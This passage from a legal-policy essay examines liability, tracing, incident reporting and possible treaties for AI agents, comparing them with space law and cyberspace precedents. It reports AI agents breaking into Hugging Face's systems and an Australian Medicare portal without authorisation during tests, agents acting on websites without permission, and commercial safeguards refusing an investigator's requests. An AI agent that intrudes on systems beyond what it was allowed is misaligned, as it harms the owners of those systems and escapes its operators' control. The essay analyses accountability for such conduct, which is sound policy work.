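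Very large harms are a difficulty for this argument, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the company in the invented example has only $100 million. Under strict liability, its expected payments are $1 million without the safeguard and $0.2 million with it. The safeguard costs $2 million and saves the company only $0.8 million, so the company has no financial reason to install it, even though it is worth installing. Negligence has the same problem, because the safeguard would then save the company at most $1 million.

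Weil's first answer is to require developers to carry insurance. If the company had to insure the whole $300 million, a fair premium would be about $3 million without the safeguard and $0.6 million with it, so the safeguard would pay for itself. The second is to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay in advance for disasters that no court could make them pay for afterwards. In Weil's example, an AI system that has to recruit patients for a drug trial deceives and coerces them. The patients' injuries are limited, but the system's behavior shows that it might do something far more harmful elsewhere. The Hugging Face intrusion is a similar warning. But American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the actual loss will rarely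 be constitutional. This second proposal would probably need legislation, and might also need the Court to change its position.

### Innovation, insurance and open-weight models

Critics reply that developers would bear all the costs of their work but receive only part of its benefits. If an AI system helps chemists find a new drug, most of the gain goes to patients and drug companies. In the invented example, strict liability stops a test that would earn the company $2.3 million, and the public loses out if the results would have been worth another $10 million to other people. In principle, the better solution is for the government to subsidise the useful work directly and still make the company pay for accidents, but a legislature may well adopt the liability without the subsidy. Yao warns that unpredictable liability may also drive developers to more lenient countries. This supports clear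 rules, but negligence, with its disputes over fractions of a per cent, is not obviously more predictable than strict liability.

The objection about insurance is more serious. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and there have been few over AI agents. The worst losses could also hit many policyholders at once, because many customers use the same few models. The nonprofits' complaint against five AI companies cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, Weil's insurance requirement would amount to a ban on the riskiest systems, unless governments intervened.

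The United States did make special liability rules for nuclear power. Under a 1957 law, since amended, each reactor operator buys as much private insurance as it can get, all operators contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and total liability is capped. A similar scheme for AI would guarantee victims some money, but the public would bear the losses above the cap, which are the ones that worried Weil most.

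The developer of an open-weight model cannot watch for misuse or switch the model off, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. Under full strict liability, it might still have to pay years later for what a stranger's modified copy does. Few universities or small companies could accept that risk. An insurer may refuse cover because it has no data, so a refusal is little evidence of danger. This weakens one possible argument for strict liability, that a model too dangerous to insure is too dangerous to publish because nobody can recall it.

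The new EU directive takes a middle course. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for defects in the whole product. The victim then usually has a business to sue. But if a private individual downloads a model and runs it unsupervised, the only person to sue may be an operator with no money.

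Strict liability is easiest to justify for tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The developer chooses the test and gets most of the benefit, while outsiders do not know it is happening and can do little to protect themselves beyond ordinary security. The case is weaker for an AI agent that a customer has bought and instructed, because the customer also controls part of the risk and benefits from taking it. Even for laboratory tests, a legislature would have to count the cost of an intrusion as damage, or a victim like Hugging Face could still lose its claim.

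## Whether an AI agent's act can be traced to someone

Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to find someone to sue. Every other rule on responsibility has the same requirement. A state is responsible for its officials and an employer for its employees, so a claimant has to know whose official or employee acted. Lawyers could usually take identification for granted in space accidents, but in cyberspace it has sometimes taken years.

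### Registered satellites and disguised hackers

A rocket launch is hard to hide, and several countries track large objects in orbit. The Registration Convention of 1975 requires a launching state to enter each object it sends into orbit in a national register and to give the UN Secretary-General the date and place of the launch, the basic orbit and the object's general function. If a party cannot identify an object that has caused it damage, Article VI requires the other parties, especially those with tracking equipment, to help as far as they can.

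The system has gaps because governments need only send the details "as soon as practicable", they describe military satellites vaguely, and they have left around one spacecraft in ten unregistered. A small piece of debris may be impossible to trace. But American trackers had watched Cosmos 954 for weeks before it fell on Canada, so nobody doubted whose it was.

Hackers register nothing, and they often work through hijacked machines, so the address in a victim's records may belong to another victim. Investigators compare the attackers' code, servers and habits with those in earlier attacks, but hackers can fake such clues. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware disabled many of the organisers' systems. Part of the code pointed to North Korea, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky worked out that somebody had planted that clue. In October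 2020 the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a victim state often can't get direct proof of what happened on territory that another state controls. So it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, but only if the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

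AI agents are harder to trace than satellites but easier to trace than hackers. They are as numerous as hackers and as hard to see, because a website receives only a connection from some computer. But the few companies that make the most capable agents usually run them in data centres where the companies can keep records. Anthropic was able to investigate the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers were using Claude through accounts on its service.

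### How the OpenAI incidents came to light

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Hugging Face could say only that the attacker seemed to be using an automated framework of a kind common in security research, with an AI model it could not identify. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents responsible were its own. OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's disclosure. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI could have identified the attacker for Hugging Face, but it had not noticed the intrusion.

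In the Medicare case, the victim had noticed nothing either. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reported that an inquiry would examine why Australian security agencies had failed to detect the entry. OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face incident. In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Stone (2026) counts 54 days from the entry to that discovery, and another 30 (29 if both dates are Australian) until OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

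Some of the first delay may be excusable, because OpenAI had billions of runs to search. The second delay is harder to defend. Stone points out that OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox, even though it had about 75 staff in Australia and a lobbying firm in regular contact with ministers' offices. OpenAI accepted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

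OpenAI has not always been the first to disclose incidents involving its agents. Nolan (2026) reported that it confirmed one involving a German wiki only after Reuters had published the story. Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more websites where agents "seemingly built by OpenAI" had acted without permission. A claimant would have to prove that OpenAI built the agents, probably by asking a court to order the company to hand over its records.

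### Duties to report an incident

Most reporting laws apply to the organisation that was attacked. In the European Union, an organisation responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires many important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. HSF Kramer notes that these duties are the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. But a victim can only report what it has noticed, and neither law requires the intruder to admit to the attack.

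Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent's reading of files on a European statistics portal probably would not qualify. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Both kinds of report go to the regulator, not to the victim.

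Every US state has a breach notification law, but these laws mainly cover organisations that hold personal data. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Most kinds of incident involve death or injury, but one kind involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether either OpenAI incident fits that description. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline.

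Australia appears to have had no law that required OpenAI to report the portal entry. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Act 2024* (2024) contains reporting duties for ransomware, which this incident did not involve. On 10 November 2026 the prime minister announced standards that would make AI companies notify the government of incidents rapidly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Its review had only recommended that ministers "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review set no rule or start date.

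The review also suggested protecting companies that report incidents and near misses. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) says this protection would follow Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that hacked organisations give them. Without some protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. But the company's report may be the only evidence of who was responsible. Parliament could address both problems by barring prosecutors from using the report itself while still letting them obtain the underlying logs.

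A duty on governments to notify each other would depend on these domestic rules. In April 1986 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Within five months states concluded a convention that requires a government to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. A similar treaty for AI agents would have achieved nothing in the Medicare case unless domestic law had also required OpenAI to tell the American government.

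### Identifiers and the Agent Name Service

An identifier for an AI agent would work much like the certificate that lets a browser check a website's identity. A registrar checks who operates the agent and issues a digital certificate containing a public key. The agent signs its requests with the matching secret key, and the website it contacts uses the public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from somebody who holds the secret key, and the registrar knows who that should be.

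Companies can already buy products that identify their own AI agents. But *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can show only that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. Some banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, quoted in the paper, explained that banks have no agreed standard for verifying an agent or finding out what the customer authorised.

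The Agent Name Service is an attempt to create a shared system that would let a victim trace a misbehaving AI agent to whoever launched it. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software projects used across the industry, launched it as a project on 10 November 2026. Lopez compares it to a combination of security certificates and the Domain Name System, which connects website names to internet addresses.

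The comparison also suggests a weakness, because many website certificates confirm only that the holder controls a domain name, and a fraudster can easily get one. The value of the Agent Name Service will depend on how carefully registrars check operators. The project is also voluntary, so operators can choose not to join.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry under government authority. It argues that AI companies should not run the registry because they would be administering the rules that govern their own conduct. Each AI agent would carry a digital "legal envelope" setting out its authority, and software would check every act against those terms before allowing it. The researchers are testing the scheme in simulations but have not yet published results.

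### Six questions about every act

The same paper lists six legal questions that someone should be able to answer about each act of an AI agent. As of early December 2026, the answers for the Medicare portal are incomplete.

| Question | The entry into the Medicare portal |
|---|---|
| For which legal person was the AI agent acting? | OpenAI, as Australia learned almost three months later |
| Did that person have authority for the act, including any authority one AI agent passed to another? | No. OpenAI accepts that the access was unauthorised |
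| Did that person have the legal capacity to act? (A child often does not.) | Yes, as a company |
| What rights and obligations follow from the act? | Unsettled, including whether Australia could recover the cost of its investigation |
| Can anyone enforce them, and how? | Possibly, through the Australian courts, but no court has ruled |
| Who is liable for the harm, and for how much? | No court has decided |

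The paper calls for answers as fast as AI agents act. This is realistic for the first three questions, because a register and a record of permissions can supply the facts. It may also work for the others when two registered agents make a payment under terms their owners agreed in advance. It would not have worked for the portal, because OpenAI and Services Australia had no such agreement, and the remaining questions involve disputes about intent, negligence and damage that a court has to decide after hearing both sides.

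### Logs that a court can rely on

A court also needs to know what the AI agent did and what people had told it to do. A useful log would record the instructions, each action with its time, and every human approval. To expose later changes, software can add to each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who altered an entry would have to recalculate all the later fingerprints, which would then no longer match a copy the operator had already given to an outsider. In US federal courts, a qualified person can certify that a computer process produces accurate records, which can remove the need for a witness to authenticate them.

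These methods protect what the operator's software recorded, but they cannot prove that the software recorded everything. The logs to be searched can also be very large. Stone reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described "petabytes of logs" from the company's agents. One petabyte would fill about 4,000 typical iPhones.

American courts can generally penalise a company for losing electronic evidence only if it should have kept the evidence for a lawsuit it could expect. The most severe penalties require proof that it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. A developer that never kept detailed logs may therefore risk less than one that kept them and deleted some. Requiring developers by law to keep logs would remove that advantage, and would probably help victims more than better fingerprints would.

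HSF Kramer expects future disputes to depend on the record of which safeguards were in place during a test, and why. A log of the AI agent's actions would not contain that information, so the law would also have to cover the decisions of the people who ran the test.

### What tracing cannot catch

A website can demand a certificate from an AI agent that tries to log in or pay for something. But Information Age reports that OpenAI told Services Australia its agent had needed no private account or password. An agent that enters through a weakness bypasses the certificate check. Services Australia could have turned away every visitor without a certificate, but that would have shut out researchers and members of the public who used the portal. An identifier would have helped only after somebody noticed the intrusion, and only if OpenAI's agents had signed everything they sent.

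An act is harder still to trace when the agent runs on an open-weight model. A person can run such a model on a private computer, remove any identifier and keep no log. Investigators could not rely on a company to search its records, as OpenAI did, so they would have to trace rented servers and payments, as they do with human hackers. They would have the same trouble tracing an AI agent that no longer had an owner.

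Governments could require companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers' identities. The US Commerce Department proposed this for foreign customers in 2024. Such checks would identify some people who run large models on rented machines, but not those who own their hardware.

Banning open-weight models would also make some investigations harder. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's commands with leading commercial AI services, the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own servers, which kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

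### Privacy and cost

If an AI agent carried a permanent identifier, websites could pool their records and learn that the same person had looked up a disease, a divorce lawyer and a political group. People can now read most websites without giving a name, but they might lose that freedom if they sent an AI agent to read for them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a "name-blind" public record, which would leave out the owner's name. This helps, but a permanent number can still reveal a person's habits. A registrar could issue a different certificate for each website and keep the list that links them. Websites would then learn less, but the registrar's list would attract hackers and governments.

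Traceability and privacy have already come into conflict over domain names. Until 2018 anyone could look up the names and addresses of many website owners. Registrars then hid most of these details to comply with EU data protection law, and investigators complained that tracing fraudsters had become slower. The privacy objection is much weaker for companies, which already appear in public registers. A law could make public the names of companies that run AI agents and require a court order to reveal the names of individuals who do.

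Logs raise a similar problem because they contain users' messages and sometimes other people's data. Legislators could limit how long companies keep logs, but with a short limit, the logs could be deleted before anyone uses them to trace an act. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it could not have found the portal entry on day 54.

Critics can also object that a large laboratory can afford detailed logs and identity checks more easily than a volunteer or a small firm can. A legislature could exempt small operators, or apply the rules only to AI agents that act on other people's systems without approval for each step. Exempting small operators would be risky, since they can rent the same models as large ones.

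Supporters of a registry rightly reply that untraceable AI agents already cost their victims money, but nobody knows how much. When Stone asked how much staff time and outside help the Medicare investigation had needed, nobody could say. Without such figures, a government cannot show that a registry would be worth its cost.

The first companies to register would also benefit least, because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges, the reduction in harm depends on how many participants register. A voluntary scheme may therefore grow slowly unless companies need to register to do business. The banks that now block outside AI agents could create that need by admitting only agents that identify themselves.

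## What the two precedents predict, and how far they can be trusted

Lawyers who want registers and liability treaties for AI agents borrow mostly from space law, while those who would rely on existing law point to cyberspace. Both precedents may be poor guides to the law of AI agents, because outer space and cyberspace were new places where familiar actors (states, companies and people) operated. An AI agent is a new kind of actor in places that already have laws.

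### A new place or a new actor

The objection most weakens the argument from cyberspace. Jack Goldsmith could dismiss the idea that cyberspace was a separate place because every online transaction had people at both ends. OpenAI was at one end of the Medicare intrusion, but nobody there had chosen the portal. A rule that requires somebody to have made that choice is hard to apply. For example, the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime requires countries to make a company liable if a manager's poor supervision made a computer crime possible, but only if a "natural person" under the company's authority committed the crime. The rule therefore does not cover poor supervision of software.

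A new place also gives special rules a clear boundary. Space law applies to an object because somebody launched it, and a launch is easy to identify. A treaty on AI agents would instead depend on a definition of "agent". The usual definition, software that acts over many steps with little human approval, is a matter of degree. A company might try to escape the treaty by having an employee click "approve" every few hundred steps.

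The lessons that carry over to AI agents come from rules that take no account of who made a decision or why. Rules that depend on intent, knowledge or consent carry over badly. The Tallinn Manual classifies an operation as a use of force by its results. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for its companies' space activities, whatever its officials wanted. Space lawyers have also already dealt with a dangerous object outside anyone's control, the satellite Cosmos 954. Registration carries over only in part, because a satellite remains one object but an AI agent can copy itself. A register of operators would probably work better than a register of agents.

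Some critics would deny that an AI agent is an actor. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agentic AI and the law, argues that regulators describe software as "reasoning" and "deciding" because they have no other vocabulary and developers use those words to sell it. The warning is fair, but plainer language would not change the fact that no person chose the Medicare portal.

International law has also admitted a new actor before. In 1948 assassins in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, a UN mediator. The UN wanted compensation, but it was unclear whether an organisation could claim it from a state. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the UN could, because its members had given it tasks it could not carry out without legal personality. Israel paid the UN $54,628 the next year. The opinion is a closer precedent for a new actor than Sputnik, but it gives little support to people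 who want AI agents to have legal duties of their own. The judges reasoned from what states had set the UN up to do, and states have given AI agents no such role. The UN also acts through people, as companies do.

### How lawyers choose an analogy

A lawyer who accepts the comparison with space still has to decide which similarity matters. In *Analogical Reasoning*, Sunstein (2021) breaks legal analogy into five steps: (1) one case has certain features; (2) a second case shares some of them; (3) the law treats the first case in a certain way; (4) some principle explains why; and (5) if that principle also covers the second case, the law should treat it the same way. Sunstein considers finding the principle the crucial and most difficult step.

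Under the Liability Convention, if a company's satellite falls on a foreign town, the launching state must pay for the damage without proof of fault. How well this rule fits an AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's network depends on why the rule exists. It may exist because people on the ground cannot protect themselves from a danger somebody else created. That reason applies fairly well to the AI agent, which somebody also set going and which also endangers people who never agreed to the risk. But if the rule exists because only the launching state has authority over an object in space, where no state has territory, the analogy fails, since the hospital's own country already governs its network. The Convention's preamble mentions prompt and fair compensation for victims, which supports the first explanation but does not settle the matter.

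Sunstein's critics think this crucial step is also the least explained. *Bad Beginnings*, a critique of Sunstein's earlier work on the subject, calls his account "spare and conclusory" because it has lawyers grasp which cases are alike without explaining how. In *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, Schauer and Spellman (2017) offer a partial explanation, arguing that people first perceive a likeness and that their knowledge, training and experience shape what they perceive. This may be why the camps disagree so persistently about AI agents. A space lawyer notices a dangerous object that somebody released, and a specialist in agency law notices an assistant that exceeded its instructions. Each can give good reasons, but may think of them only after perceiving the likeness.

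The choice of analogy has practical effects. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes an "analogy trap" in which policymakers fit AI into categories they already have. Those who treat AI as a tool turn to product liability, those who treat it as infrastructure turn to safety regulation, and those who treat it as an intermediary turn to the rules for online platforms. The paper warns that governments then regulate piecemeal, with no shared account of who is responsible for what. In a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas listed 55 analogies for AI and argued that analogies influence which problems reach the policy agenda, how legislators debate them and how judges rule.

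An analogy with nuclear power would have led to different rules from those for space or cyberspace. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident without proof of fault, and victims generally cannot sue its suppliers. By that analogy, the company that runs an AI agent would be liable for the harm the agent causes, but its government and the separate company that built the model would not be.

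### The three records by date

The table starts space law with Sputnik, cyberspace with a 1998 UN resolution on information security that Russia proposed, and AI agents with the entry into the Medicare portal.

| | Outer space | Cyberspace | AI agents (to early December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event | October 1957: Sputnik | December 1998: Russia's UN resolution | June 2026: Medicare portal |
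| First agreement that existing law applies | December 1961: General Assembly resolution | 2013: experts from 15 states; 2021: all UN members | None on AI agents in general; 2019 for autonomous weapons |
| First binding special rule | 1963: ban on nuclear tests in space; 1967: Outer Space Treaty | 2001: Council of Europe's cybercrime convention | No treaty specifically on AI agents |
| First liability rule between states | 1967, with details in 1972 | None | None |
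| First known payment between states | 1981: Cosmos 954 | None | None |

States agreed within about four years of Sputnik that international law applied in space, and had a general treaty within ten. They took almost 15 years to reach the same agreement about cyberspace, and after nearly 28 years they still have no liability rule for it. The binding rules for cyberspace deal mainly with crime. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved the UN cybercrime convention, which also began as a Russian proposal and needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

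The intervals depend on where the count starts, which is a physical event for outer space (Sputnik) and a diplomatic one for cyberspace (the 1998 resolution). If the cyberspace count began with Robert Morris's worm in 1988, the first agreement would have taken 25 years. The table also omits some law that applies to AI agents but is not specific to them. The Council of Europe opened a general convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that international law applies to military AI.

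### Autonomous weapons and the UN's call

The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest parallel so far to negotiating rules for AI agents. These weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision on each one. In November 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful arms, agreed to discuss them. Attribution should be comparatively easy for these weapons, since a state is responsible for what its own armed forces use. Even so, the parties took 13 years to decide to start developing rules.

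Governments took that decision in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the rules could be binding or optional. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had wanted more. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reported that they had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027.

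The obstacle was the Convention's consensus rule, not a lack of support. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on these weapons, as Løvold reported. But any one of the Convention's 128 parties can block an agreement, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening this one. The same forum banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had deployed them widely. Consensus can therefore produce binding rules on a new weapon if no major military power wants to keep it.

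Supporters of a treaty could leave the forum, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. That effort produced a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would count as a binding special rule, but it might not bind any of the countries that build the most advanced ones.

Two days after the Geneva decision, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop it within a year, with independent oversight. The UN's news service, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), described a call to "begin discussions", which countries could satisfy much more easily. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone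 else will have to keep pressing for the framework.

The proposed framework would include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. allAfrica's list does not mention compensation. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council a day later that accountability must reach the companies that build AI. He compared them with the makers of aircraft and medicines. Those industries answer mainly to national regulators and courts, so the comparison does not point towards a treaty like the one for space.

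The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, went further on payment, saying when asked that an AI laboratory should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted small states to buy a model only if they could cut off access to it in an emergency. Barbados could get that power through a contract, without waiting for a treaty. But the contract would not help against an agent that Barbados had never bought, which was the situation Australia faced in June.

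### A forecast from 2002

Lawyers have already used space law to forecast how law would develop in cyberspace. *Where No Lawyer Has Gone Before?* (Weitzel, 2002) sets out what cyberspace lawyers could learn from space law. Enough time has passed to compare the article with what happened, but it gives advice as well as predictions, so the comparison is only a rough test of forecasting from precedent.

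Weitzel thought the rules for the high seas and outer space were a better guide to sovereignty in cyberspace than the law of the air, and suggested treating cyberspace as common to all because it has no tangible territory. States did nearly the opposite. The UN experts who agreed in 2013 that international law applies to cyberspace also recognised each state's jurisdiction over computer infrastructure on its territory. The African Union's strict view of unauthorised entry is much closer to the rule for aircraft.

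Weitzel also recommended considering universal jurisdiction for cybercrime, so that any state could prosecute an offender, as with pirates. The cybercrime conventions instead base jurisdiction mainly on where the crime took place and the nationality of the people involved.

Weitzel's predictions about private contracts and informal standards were more accurate. He expected both to matter a great deal. Terms of service now govern much of what people do online, and in the UN talks states have agreed on voluntary norms more easily than on binding ones. Weitzel also correctly expected liability rules for cyberspace to be very different from those for outer space. The article predicted a phase of more formal international agreements too, though not soon. The UN cybercrime convention arguably fits that prediction, but the prediction is hard to disprove because it has no date.

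Weitzel's successful forecasts came from looking at who was acting and why. Weitzel noticed that two rival governments had dominated early space activity, that only wealthy countries could afford it, and that businesses drove the growth of the internet. The failures came from treating cyberspace as the same kind of place as outer space. One article is a small sample, but it suggests that the place-against-actor objection applied to cyberspace too. A forecaster of AI agent law should pay less attention to whether an agent resembles a satellite and more to who controls agents and what those people and governments want.

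### Conditions that differ

In the 1960s, a treaty on space depended mainly on two governments agreeing. Cyberspace never had so few important actors, because an attack on a computer network can be cheap. AI agents are somewhere in between. Guterres said in Barbados that the capacity to turn AI into weapons lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, which is closer to the situation in space in 1967 than in cyberspace in 1998. But a treaty between two governments would not reach everyone who runs an open-weight model.

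Private ownership makes AI more like the internet than like outer space. Governments ran nearly all early spaceflight, so they took on little risk when they accepted responsibility for private ventures. A government that accepted responsibility for AI agents today would immediately be answerable for the conduct of some of its largest companies. Guterres said power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons".

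In August 1960 the lawyer Arnold Knauth, whom Weitzel cites, thought about 50 successful launches were too few to create customary law. AI agents act far more often than rockets fly, but what they do in private data centres adds nothing to custom, which comes from the conduct of states. AI also changes faster than rockets did. If a treaty took ten years, as the Outer Space Treaty did, the agents its drafters had in mind would be long out of use.

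The law professor Rebecca Crootof calls treaties that new technology has overtaken "jurisprudential space junk", which is also the title of her chapter on them. A 1936 agreement, for example, generally required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew in a safe place before sinking the ship. Submarines had no room for the crew and were in danger on the surface, and both sides largely ignored the rule in the Second World War. Space law has aged too, as the debris problem shows. According to the European Society of International Law (ESIL), the space treaties protect the environment of space mainly to keep space activities safe.

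Special rules can also miss harm caused in a new way. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to a satellite of the American company Viasat. Tepper, Shackelford and colleagues (2024), in *The Sixth Warfighting Domain?*, note that Russia, which denied responsibility, also had missiles that could destroy satellites. A missile strike on the satellite would arguably have counted as damage by a space object, so the Liability Convention could have applied. The Convention does not cover an attack through a computer network, although the customers lost the same service they would have lost in a missile strike. A treaty that applied only to "AI agents" could likewise fail to cover harm from a slightly different kind of system.

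Perhaps the most important condition is whether the leading states want rules. Both superpowers did in the 1960s, because each feared that the other would put nuclear weapons in orbit. The evidence for AI is less encouraging. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the agreement AI executives signed with President Trump in September focused mainly on self-regulation. Unusually, several AI executives have asked for a slowdown. Their support could make legislation easier, but companies cannot ratify a treaty on behalf of states.

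The conditions of the 1960s no longer hold in space either. *Outer Space Exploration and the Sustainability* describes a shift from two superpowers to many states and private companies. Tepper and colleagues find that treaty-making is gridlocked for both space and cyberspace, and propose that several forums develop non-binding agreements on attacks that involve both. The contrast between the two precedents may therefore be due less to differences between space and cyberspace than to when states wrote the rules. If so, the Outer Space Treaty would be hard to repeat for AI agents.

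### Predictions that could turn out false

If AI agents follow the record of space, three things should happen:

- By the end of 2036, the United States and China will both have joined a treaty that makes states responsible for AI agents run by private companies. The prediction fails if either stays out.
- By the end of 2041, a treaty will require states to pay for some harm by AI agents without proof of fault.
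- By the end of 2050, one state will have paid another for such harm, probably in a settlement that admits nothing.

The cyberspace record supports different predictions:

- By the end of 2031, all UN members will have agreed by consensus that existing international law applies to states' use of AI agents. (Cyberspace took much longer, but diplomats can now reuse the wording.)
- At that date, the United States, the EU and the African Union will still disagree about whether a state breaches another's sovereignty if its AI agent enters a foreign system and does no damage.
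- The first UN treaty specifically on AI agents, if there is one, will deal with crime or cooperation between authorities, not with payments between states.
- No state will have paid another for an AI agent's intrusion by the end of 2050. A single payment would refute this.

The cyberspace predictions look more likely, because AI agents, like cyberspace, are privately owned and change quickly, and at least one leading state is reluctant to accept binding rules. The autonomous weapons talks offer an early test. If they produce a binding protocol by the end of 2028 and the United States and Russia accept it, that will greatly strengthen the case for following the space precedent. A voluntary text, or another extension of the talks, would fit the cyberspace record.

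Neither record is much help in predicting national law, which is moving faster. Australia, for example, plans to legislate in 2027. The first binding rules written specifically for AI agents will therefore probably be national. A treaty that came into force before any such statute would prove this prediction wrong.

The history of space and cyberspace gives little support to the common expectation that a disaster will force governments to agree. States concluded the Outer Space Treaty 11 years before Cosmos 954 fell on Canada. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage, according to an American government estimate. The United States, Britain and other governments blamed the Russian military. No state is known to have received compensation, and no treaty on liability followed.
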